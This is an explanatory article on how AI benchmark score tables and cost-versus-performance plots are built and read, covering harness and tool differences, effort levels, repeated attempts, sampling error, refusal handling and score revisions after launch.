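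ARC Prize decided to report both Standard harness and adapter scores on its leaderboard from then on, with the harness labelled. It presents the Standard scores as a comparison of models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter scores as a measure of how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Reporting both seems right, because neither score can replace the other. A company choosing a model to build on will learn more from the adapter scores, provided that competing models also ran with their own labs' features. The Standard scores are a fairer basis for claiming that one model is better than another at learning new games.

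### Instructions and tools

For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra a developer message, an instruction that an application adds to the user's request. OpenAI used it to tell Astra to avoid excessive test files and unrelated cleanup, and to follow the project's conventions. These instructions are close to the grading rules, since FrontierCode fails a patch that changes files outside the task. OpenAI says it took the message from a similar section in Codex and did not optimise it for the test.

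Anthropic tried a similar instruction on Fable 5.1. With it, the model made fewer out-of-scope edits, but Anthropic reported scores from runs without the instruction to stay consistent with the official evaluation. On the larger version of FrontierCode 1.1, Astra is 0.9 points ahead of Fable 5.1, and the message could easily account for that lead. OpenAI attaches the footnote only to Astra's scores, so part of Astra's 3.9-point gain over Sol may also come from the message.

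Tools can change a score even more. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% from the image alone and 86.2% with a tool for cropping images and a place to run code. On GDP.pdf, where models answer questions about professional documents, the same kinds of tools made almost no difference (85.4% without, 85.1% with). A reader therefore can't apply a standard correction to a score that lacks a "with tools" or "no tools" label.

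A score also depends on the form of the input. On OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins, Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text, and Mythos 5 scored 67.1%. Databricks, which owns the benchmark, had Fable 5 read the same documents as images and got 57.9%. The two runs also differed in their safeguards, but Anthropic says that parsing the raw files substantially lowers every model's score.

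### Effort levels and repeated attempts

OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, while Anthropic reports the score at the highest available level. These rules usually select the same run, except when more effort lowers the score. In OpenAI's table, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score comes from the run at high effort. TNW reports that the draft OpenAI had sent to journalists showed 98.6%, which matches the run at max effort.

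On FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 solved more problems correctly as its effort rose, but above medium effort it also made more small changes nobody asked for, such as an edit to a documentation page. Its overall score therefore peaked at medium effort, at 63.6%. Anthropic reported the effort level with that score and explained the decline at higher effort. OpenAI's table lists the same 63.6% without the effort level, so readers can't tell from it that Fable 5.1 reached that score at a fairly cheap setting.

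A lab also has to decide how many times to run each task and how to combine the attempts. Anthropic's results on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and web tasks, show three ways of doing this with the same three attempts per task:

| Model | Average over all attempts | Solved at least once in three | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
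| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% |

Labs usually call the first two measures Pass@1 and Pass@3, and Anthropic writes the last one as Pass³. Opus 5 leads on Pass@1 and Opus 4.8 leads on Pass@3, while Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 tie on Pass³. Pass@3 is the relevant measure for someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, and Pass³ is the relevant one for work that has to succeed every time without supervision.

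The three columns also show how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If Fable 5.1 had a 77.8% chance on every attempt at every task, it would solve 98.9% of tasks at least once and 47.1% all three times. The real figures are much closer together, so it must solve most tasks every time and fail some every time. Anthropic describes the same pattern on Terminal-Bench-Science, where on two thirds of the tasks a given model succeeds either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. Extra attempts do little to reduce the uncertainty in such a benchmark. With only 70 tasks, the standard error is still 3.5 to 4.5 points after 700 attempts.

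Another way to use repeated attempts is voting, in which the model answers a question many times and only its most common answer counts. Suppose a model gets each question right 40% of the time and spreads its other answers over many different wrong ones. The same model would score 40% with a single attempt per question and nearly 100% with a vote over 64 attempts, at 64 times the cost.

Two launches drew criticism for comparing scores based on voting over many answers with scores that didn't use voting. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini had answered each question 32 times, and the majority answer counted when enough attempts agreed. GPT-4's score was a "5-shot" result, meaning it answered once after seeing five example questions in the prompt. With that method, Gemini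 Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. In February 2025, xAI published a chart of mathematics contest scores that used voting over 64 answers for Grok 3 but no voting for OpenAI's o3-mini.

### Which tasks counted

In BenchCAD, a model writes code to recreate a mechanical part from pictures of it. The score measures how much the resulting shape overlaps with the original part. Anthropic made three changes to the test. It corrected a typo in the instructions that had swapped the camera positions, and it made the grader accept a valid type of shape that had caused errors. It also graded the last block of code in an answer instead of the first. The benchmark's developers have since adopted the first two changes.

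OpenAI marks the Claude scores on BenchCAD with a footnote about these changes. Fable 5.1 scores 84.3% and Astra 95.9%. All three changes remove ways for a model to lose points unfairly, so they probably helped Claude if they had any effect, and they can't explain Astra's lead. Anthropic also ran only a random 1,000 of the 17,900 parts. It says scores on this sample have stayed within one percentage point of those on the full set.

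For OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Anthropic ran the August 2026 version of the tasks with later fixes, including its own corrections to the setup and grading scripts. It warned that the results are not comparable with those in its Opus 5 system card, and it reran its older models under the new conditions. OpenAI used a subset of the tasks that works without internet access. It took the Claude scores from the official leaderboard and noted that they do not include Anthropic's modifications. Reports published within days of each other therefore used at least two different sets of tasks under the name "OSWorld 2.0".

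Labs also leave out tasks that they consider broken. ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled version. Anthropic removed 34 of the benchmark's 200 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. It also removed 16 of the 1,251 problems in the Legal Agent Benchmark because their data was faulty, and it says it identified them before testing. The timing matters because a lab that looks for faults after seeing the results tends to look hardest at the tasks its model failed.

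### What happens when a safeguard steps in

Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on in most of these tests, but the effect of triggering them varied by benchmark. On OSWorld, a task scored zero if it triggered the safeguards. On other benchmarks, a fallback model took over, either Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 depending on the subject, so Fable 5.1's score could include points earned by another model.

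How testers handle refusals can decide where a model ranks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5, the previous version, ranked at or near the top in independent tests when Opus 4.8 answered the prompts Fable 5 had refused, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and still scored 53%, the highest recorded at the time.

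Sometimes only one model in a comparison has its safeguards on. On Toolathlon, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with safeguards and the other Claude models without them. The safeguards ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts, and those four counted as failures. In another 11, a fallback model did some or all of the work. If Fable 5.1 had succeeded in all four stopped attempts, its average would have risen from 77.8% to 79.0%, still below Opus 5's 80.6%. The safeguards could therefore explain the whole gap only if the fallback model also failed in several attempts that Fable 5.1 would have completed.

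### Who grades, and by what rule

When a language model grades the answers, labs may not all use the same one. DRACO, a test of writing research reports, originally used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its grader. That model is no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 instead. Anthropic notes that, according to the paper that introduced DRACO, the choice of grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the models. Rankings from a single grader are therefore fairly reliable, but Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with those in the paper.

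HealthBench Professional is a set of clinical tasks. OpenAI graded answers with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.8, and the two labs' scores for Fable 5.1 differ by four points. The scoring formula makes a larger difference, since an adjustment that penalises long answers lowers Fable 5.1's raw score in Anthropic's run from 74.2% to 62.1%.

The widest gap comes from the rule for partial success. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, a language model checks each piece of work against a list of criteria, typically more than 50. Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria, but it met every criterion on only 19.1% of the problems. The second number is the benchmark's standard measure. It suits a law firm that can't use a contract with one serious mistake, but it also counts a document with one minor flaw as a complete failure.

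Automatic tests can also be too strict. DeepSWE grades code with hidden tests, which its developers often wrote with a single solution in mind. Anthropic read through Fable 5.1's failures and judged some of the solutions to be as good as the expected one or more careful. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it left the score at 67.4%.

### Reading the notes under a table

A footnote on one cell often describes a difference from the rest of the row, as with Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierCode. The notes for a whole table give the defaults, such as the effort level, and may also contain the most important warning.

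Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 has a row for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. In that row, the "Fable 5.2" column contains a score for Mythos 5.2, the "Fable 5.1" column one for Mythos 5.1, and the GPT-6 Astra column one for GPT-6 Cyber. The Opus 5.5 score is for the model without safeguards. Anthropic labels all of this in the cells. It adds below the table that each lab's scores on this benchmark come from different tasks, so the 15-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber was not measured on a common test.

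Footnotes can also be wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described a change to BenchCAD's grading that was not yet in place when Anthropic ran the tests. The published scores stayed the same, so a reader relying on the original description could not have noticed the error.

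## What a score table shows well and what it leaves out

OpenAI's nine tables for Astra have 40 rows in total and six columns of models, which makes 240 cells, 91 of which contain a dash instead of a score. A table can present this many results at once, give each score exactly and show which ones are missing. It usually leaves out how much a score would change in a second run, how consistently the model succeeds, what the result cost, and whether the score has changed since launch.

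### Exact numbers and dashes

Exact figures let readers check a score against the size of the benchmark, which they can't do with an unlabelled point on a chart. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.44 percentage points. Every entry in OpenAI's row is within 0.1 points of a whole number of problems. Astra's 97.6% is 40 problems, Fable 5.1's 87.8% is 36, Sol's 83.0% is 34 and Opus 5's 73.2% is 30. An entry of 86% would have to be a mistake or an average over several runs.

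A dash in a score table marks a comparison that the reader can't make, and it is easy to lose in copying. Zeeb (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 70% on ExploitBench and 12.5% on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. In OpenAI's table, both scores belong to Opus 5, and the two Fable columns have dashes. Zeeb probably skipped the dashes and read the next score in each row as Fable 5.1's.

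### Sampling error

The problems in a benchmark are a sample of the many problems that its authors could have written. A model that solves 36 of these 41 might have solved 33 or 39 of another 41 that were just as hard. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent problems, with one attempt at each, then:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

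For Fable 5.1, *p* is 0.878 and *n* is 41, so the standard error is √(0.878 × 0.122 / 41) ≈ 0.051, or 5.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 78% to 98%. For Astra, the formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points, but it works poorly this close to 100%, since the interval would extend past a perfect score.

The same formula gives a quick guide to other benchmarks:

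| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error at a score of 50% | Standard error at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 | 7.8 points | 6.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 points | 4.9 points |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 4.7 points | 3.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. Repeated attempts at the same tasks also help, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of noise: which questions the benchmark happens to contain, and the luck of the model's answers to them. If *V* is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, *W* is the average variance of its answers to a single question, and *K* is the number of attempts, then:

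standard error = √((V + W/K)/n)

More attempts per question shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, which makes *V* 1/12 and *W* 1/6. Two attempts cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

Two runs can also produce the same score by solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on an earlier, 48-problem version of the benchmark. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved only four both times. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, warns that scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

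The simple formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get them all wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for an Anthropic model on DROP with the simple formula and 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so an error bar in a launch post may be too short.

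### When a lead is more than chance

Astra leads Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 by 9.8 points. If the two scores came from separate samples of problems, the standard error of the difference would be √(5.1² + 2.4²), or 5.6 points. The lead is 1.7 times that error, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

But the models worked on the same problems, so part of the noise is shared: an unusually hard set would lower both scores. A paired comparison removes this by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question. Miller recommends the method and gives a formula for it:

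standard error of the difference = √(a² + b² − 2rab)

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' standard errors, and *r* is the correlation between their results on individual questions. If *a* and *b* are equal and *r* is 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference between the two scores by 29%. Pairing requires no extra model runs, but it needs the results for each question, and a score table has only the averages.

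In this row, Astra missed just one problem, so a reader can still compare it with Fable 5.1 by considering two cases. If Fable 5.1 missed that problem too, there are four problems that only Astra solved and none that only Fable 5.1 solved. Two equally good models would produce a 4–0 split, in either direction, one time in eight. If Fable 5.1 solved the problem that Astra missed, the split is 5–1, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. The row therefore favors Astra over Fable 5.1, but not conclusively. Astra's ten-problem lead over Opus 5 is far too large to explain by chance.

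Comparing several models at once makes a false finding more likely. Six models form 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce 0.75 false differences per row on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six open models on 1,497 shared questions and concludes that a ranking requires both pairing the models' results on each question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

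Miller also shows how a better table could change a reader's conclusion. He compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three tests. Dreadnought scores 3.1 points higher on coding and 2.7 higher on multilingual mathematics, and Galleon scores 2.5 higher on harder mathematics. The standard errors of these differences are 2.1, 1.7 and 0.7 points, in that order, so Galleon's lead is the only one that chance can't easily explain. A table of scores alone would make Dreadnought look better, because it leads on two of the three tests. Miller suggests printing the number of questions and the standard error with each score, and adding a second table of paired differences.

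Miller wrote this at Anthropic, which now gives standard errors for some benchmarks, including the 3.5 to 4.5 points for Terminal-Bench-Science. Those errors are small next to Fable 5.1's lead of more than 23 points over Opus 5, but they matter for Opus 5's lead over Fable 5. That lead is 8.6 points in OpenAI's table and only 4.3 in the Anthropic figures reproduced by Vellum, a company that sells an AI assistant. OpenAI gives no error figures for any of the 40 rows in its table. Meta gave simple confidence intervals for a number of benchmarks in its 2024 report on Llama 3, but Miller found that some were probably too narrow and others too wide.

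### Being right every time

Most entries in a score table are averages, which hide how consistently a model succeeds, as the Toolathlon results showed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs of coffee in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

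These five models could all do the tasks, since each scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. Across all 18 models, scores on this lenient measure were 7.6 to 80.1 points higher than on the strict one. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates don't apply to easy tasks in general. The gap between the measures is still informative, because the same prompts produced both.

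*EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on changes in land seen in satellite images, counts how many times each model was right in three passes over 226 questions. Those counts give the same three measures as Anthropic's Toolathlon results:

| Model | Average over three passes | Right all three times | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 77.0% | 85.0% |
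| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 68.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 18.6% | 62.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31.1% | 19.5% | 42.9% |

An ordinary score table would show Astra and DeepSeek Flash as equals. But over three passes, Astra gave mixed results on only 18 questions, compared with 49 for DeepSeek Flash. Astra also had more questions that it never got right, 34 to 23. GPT-6 Luna's nine-point lead over Qwen 3.7 Flash disappears when a question counts as correct only if all three passes are right.

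### A score without its price

A table of each model's highest scores usually omits how much money and time each score took, though these amounts differ between models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Astra is only 0.3 points ahead of its predecessor Sol, but TNW reports that Astra costs 75% more per task at maximum effort. A customer who cared only about the kind of work this index tests would have little reason to upgrade.

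The row for the coding benchmark DeepSWE is similar, with Astra at 74.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8%. According to Zeeb, Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for Flash, while OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for Astra. Flash therefore costs about a thirteenth as much per token. It may use more tokens per task, so its cost per task could be closer to Astra's, but the table gives neither token counts nor cost per task.

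Leaving out time and cost can also hide an advantage. On OSWorld 2.0, the table shows that Astra scored 72.6% and Sol 65.7%. Astra was also faster in a simulation, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with about 75 for Sol, but OpenAI reports this only in the text of its post.

Time limits can differ between models in the same row, too. OpenAI removed the six-hour limit on ExploitGym for Astra and Sol, and says this made little difference because both models are fast. The footnote doesn't mention the Claude models in that row, so they may have had less time.

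A second column could give the cost of each score. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model's index score of 65, the highest of 74 models, alongside a cost of $26.54 and a time of 44 minutes per task. The model is the most expensive of the 73 in the cost ranking, and it wrote 275 million output tokens over the whole index, compared with a median of 72.8 million. These figures don't show how much of its score the model would keep at a lower effort level.

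### Figures that changed after launch

The changes that Forlini found in OpenAI's launch post for Astra affected five benchmarks. The last column below gives the scores in the version of the post from September 5, two days after launch:

| Benchmark | Model | First version | Changed to | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
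| Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
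| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Five of the eight scores went back to their original values. The three lasting changes raised Astra's score by 0.2 points and the two Claude models' scores by 1.5 and 1.9 points, so they don't suggest that OpenAI meant to improve Astra's position permanently. But the archived copy from about 5:20 p.m. on launch day, soon after most people could first open the post, had the halved hallucination rate and the lowest FrontierMath score for Fable 5.1. Anyone who copied those two numbers that evening got a more flattering picture of Astra than the first or later version gives.

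OpenAI's explanation, that most evaluations vary by a few points, could account for the FrontierMath scores, since four problems out of 41 is about two standard errors. It doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced one run with another and then switched back. The changes in hallucination rates look more like a switch between two versions of the test than noise, because both models' rates fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and then returned to exactly their earlier values.

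Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of test items, so readers can't settle the question. With 100 items, a 4.2% rate would have a standard error of 2 points, and a fall to 2% could easily be due to chance. Chance would be an unlikely explanation with 1,000 items, because the standard error would be only 0.6 points.

OpenAI gave two different explanations for the change in Sol's ExploitBench score. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. In a footnote to its post, it instead called the 5.5% "an artifact of the 300-turn limit in the benchmark" and said Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%, a large lead over either Sol score.

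There may have been other changes. Zeeb's article, dated September 3, lists Astra at 37.8% and Sol at 28.7% on the biology benchmark GeneBench Pro, while the September 5 version of the post lists them at 37.1% and 32.3%. If Zeeb copied the scores correctly, Astra's lead shrank from 9.1 points to 4.8. Claude Fable 5 scores 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in the English post of September 5 but 90.2% in OpenAI's Japanese version of September 10, a difference of one problem.

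Late changes can have ordinary causes. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that model versions, settings and graders often keep changing in the last days before a launch. Chen would like companies to state what changed in an evaluation whenever they revise a score. Anthropic did something close to this in June 2026, when it added a dated changelog to the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication. The changelog records, for example, that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not at max. OpenAI's post has no changelog, so readers had to compare archived copies to find the changes.

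### Bold type, columns and bars

Labs commonly bold the highest score in each row, often without testing whether the lead is statistically significant, as Miller points out. On the main version of FrontierCode 1.1, Claude Fable 5 scores 53.5%, Opus 5 53.4% and Astra 53.3%. Bold type would single out Fable 5 for a lead of 0.1 points. Bolding every score that isn't clearly worse than the best would be more accurate. Artificial Analysis made this kind of distinction in its text, which said that Fable 5.1 had the highest rating on its office-work benchmark, GDPval-AA v2, but that the lead over Opus 5 was within the confidence interval.

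Which model leads a row also depends on which models the table includes. OpenAI's tables include no Meta models. Zeeb reports that earlier in the same week, Meta had published a DeepSWE score of 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, higher than all six scores in OpenAI's row. OpenAI may not have had time to add it, but a reader who saw only the table would think Astra held the record.

Charts made from a table usually show only part of it. OpenAI put results from five benchmarks at the top of its Astra post: Terminal-Bench Science, ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench. Astra leads on all five, and the rows where another model scores higher appear only in the tables further down. A missing bar in a chart is also harder to notice than a dash in a table. Zeeb's chart for Agents' Last Exam, a computer-use benchmark, has bars only for Astra and Sol, although the September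 5 table also has scores for two Claude models. One of them, Opus 5, scores closer to Astra than Sol does.

Bars can also misrepresent scores. A vertical axis that starts above zero exaggerates differences, and sometimes the bars are drawn at the wrong height. OpenAI's launch video for GPT-5 in August 2025 included a bar chart of SWE-bench scores. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* called it "badly botched". The labels read 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for the older model o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o, but the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. The o3 bar should have been more than twice as tall as the GPT-4o bar. Viewers could spot the mistake because the scores were printed on the chart.

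## How a performance-versus-cost plot is built

Labs began putting charts of score against cost in their launch posts after researchers showed that a high score can come simply from spending more on each answer.

### How cost came onto the chart

In *AI leaderboards are no longer useful* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan argued for performance-versus-cost plots for agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to complete one task. Voting over many answers can raise accuracy, and when a program can check the answers, accuracy may keep rising through millions of calls. A leaderboard that ranks agents only by accuracy therefore favors whoever spends the most.

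The three Princeton researchers tested their argument on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They reran LDB, LATS and Reflexion, agents with some of the highest reported scores. These agents run their code on the example tests in the problem description, and if a test fails, they debug the code or try another solution.

For comparison, the researchers built three much simpler strategies. "Retry" runs the same model again, up to five times, when its code fails an example test. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature setting, which makes the model's output more random. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. None of the three had access to the tests that decided the final score.

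The *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful* reports results from five runs of each system. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than the warming baseline. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Among systems with similar accuracy, costs differed by a factor of nearly 100. None of the papers that introduced the agents gave cost figures.

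This is a strong argument against ranking agents by accuracy alone, but a weaker one against the agents themselves. HumanEval has no difficult problems, and the models had probably seen many of its problems in training, which would help the simple strategies. Kapoor and colleagues accept that debugging may be worth its cost on harder tasks.

They also argued that the horizontal axis should be in dollars. Researchers who want to know why a model improved can compare computing power, but a developer choosing a model needs to know what it will cost. A company can also choose a substitute for cost that makes its model look better. The AI company Mistral had promoted a model with a chart of performance against active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token. On that chart, Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, although one hosting company charged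 twice as much for Mixtral.

OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), plots accuracy against computing power in two charts, one for training and one for answering. In both, o1's accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics contest, rises steadily. The computing-power axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computing power by the same factor, and they show no dollar amounts. The text gives some idea of how much more computing power higher accuracy takes: o1 solved 74% of the problems with one answer each, 83% with a vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring function chose among 1,000.

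Dollar figures came three months later, with the preview version of o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists scores of 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize said efficiency would be "a required metric" from then on, but at first it published costs only for the six-sample runs.

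OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. ARC Prize later filled in the missing costs and revised the others twice, using the prices of other models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original cost of $6,677 for a run on 400 public puzzles. That run used 111 million tokens, so the price was about $60 per million. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro. The 75.7% run used 33.5 million tokens, which gives these costs:

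| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $201 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 |

The middle figure is consistent with the roughly $200 reported in Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. At that price, the whole run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for the leaderboard on which ARC Prize had ranked it first. One row of ARC Prize's table still seems to use the March price. It lists $66,772 for the run on the public puzzles. At $80 per million tokens, that run would cost $8,880.

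Costs soon fell by far more than these revisions had changed them. *GPT-5.2 Just Redefined Reality* reports ARC Prize's comparison from a year later, in which GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the same benchmark for about $11 per task. The o3 preview had scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 per task. A table of scores would show only a small improvement.

### Cost in the launches of 2026

In June 2026, Microsoft added a column for average token usage to the results table for a new model. *Intelligence Per Dollar* (2026) reports that the model scored 71.6 on SWE-bench Verified with about a third of the tokens that Claude Haiku 4.5 used. A token column doesn't show which model is cheaper, however. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and cost $1,498 to test, while GPT-5.1 used 81 million and cost $859.

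Anthropic's charts for Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, linked the adjustable effort setting to business customers' growing concern about their AI bills. The charts let Anthropic compare models at equal cost. For example, it said Opus 5 passed about 1.5 times as many AutomationBench tasks as the next-best model for the same cost per task. It also compared costs at nearly equal scores, reporting that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on the coding benchmark CursorBench 3.2 at half the cost.

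OpenAI built much of its November launch around claims of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results with fewer output tokens, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists the comparisons:

| Benchmark | New model | Compared with | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 5.2 points higher | Less than a third |
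| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.5 points higher | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 9 points higher | Less than a third |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 (legal work) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | More than double | About a sixth |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | Within 0.5 points | About a fifth |

Lower prices can't explain all of these savings. OpenAI cut Astra's input and output prices by 20% and its price for cached input by 60%. Even if GPT-6 Astra's whole bill had been for cached input, the price cut would have lowered it by only 60%, so GPT-6.2 Astra must also have used fewer tokens. Fable 5.2 has the same input and output prices as GPT-6.2 Astra, and its cached input is cheaper. If both costs are based on list prices, nearly all of the twentyfold difference between them must come from the number of tokens used.

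OpenAI pointed out that the scores in the comparison with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam don't cover quite the same tasks. Fable 5.2's leaderboard results leave out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

### From tokens to dollars

To build a plot, a tester takes these steps:

1. Run the whole benchmark at every effort level, with the same tasks, harness and tools each time.
2. Record the score of each attempt and the number of tokens of each type.
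3. Multiply each token count by the list price for that type.
4. Add up the costs and divide by the number of attempts.
5. Plot the average score against the average cost, with one point per effort level, and join each model's points in order of effort.
6. Mark the points that belong to the Pareto frontier.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to this formula:

cost per task = (*I* × *pI* + *W* × *pW* + *R* × *pR* + *O* × *pO*) / (1,000,000 × *N*)

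Over the whole run, *I* is the number of ordinary input tokens, *W* the number of input tokens written to the cache, *R* the number read from it, and *O* the number of output tokens. Each *p* is the price per million tokens of that type, and *N* is the number of attempts. Some providers charge extra for writing to the cache because rereading the text then costs less.

The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* lists the prices for Opus 5. The token counts below are invented, for a benchmark of 100 tasks with one attempt each:

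| Token type | Tokens in the run | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 2 million | $5.00 | $10 |
| Cache writes | 8 million | $6.25 | $50 |
| Cache reads | 120 million | $0.50 | $60 |
| Output | 4 million | $25.00 | $100 |
| **Total** | **134 million** | | **$220** |

Dividing $220 by 100 gives $2.20 per task. Output makes up 3% of the tokens but 45% of the cost. Charging all the input at the ordinary price would give $7.50 per task, and counting only the output would give $1.00.

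The proportions in this example are realistic. When Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra through its index at max effort, the model processed 1.68 billion input tokens and generated 54.3 million output tokens, about 3% as many. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives an average of 27,000 output tokens per task in an earlier run. At $50 per million, those tokens cost $1.35 of the $3.26 total per task, so the other $1.91 must have been spent on input.

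The price list alone is a poor guide to cost per task. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, even though the two had the same base prices.

The cost has to cover everything that went into the score. If a score is an average over five attempts per task, the tester divides the total cost by five. If it comes from a vote over 64 answers, the cost of each task must include all 64. Failed attempts count too, and a few very long ones can raise the average a lot. In the HumanEval study, one version of LATS was still running on one problem after five hours. The researchers marked the problem as failed but left its cost out, so the plotted cost for that version was too low.

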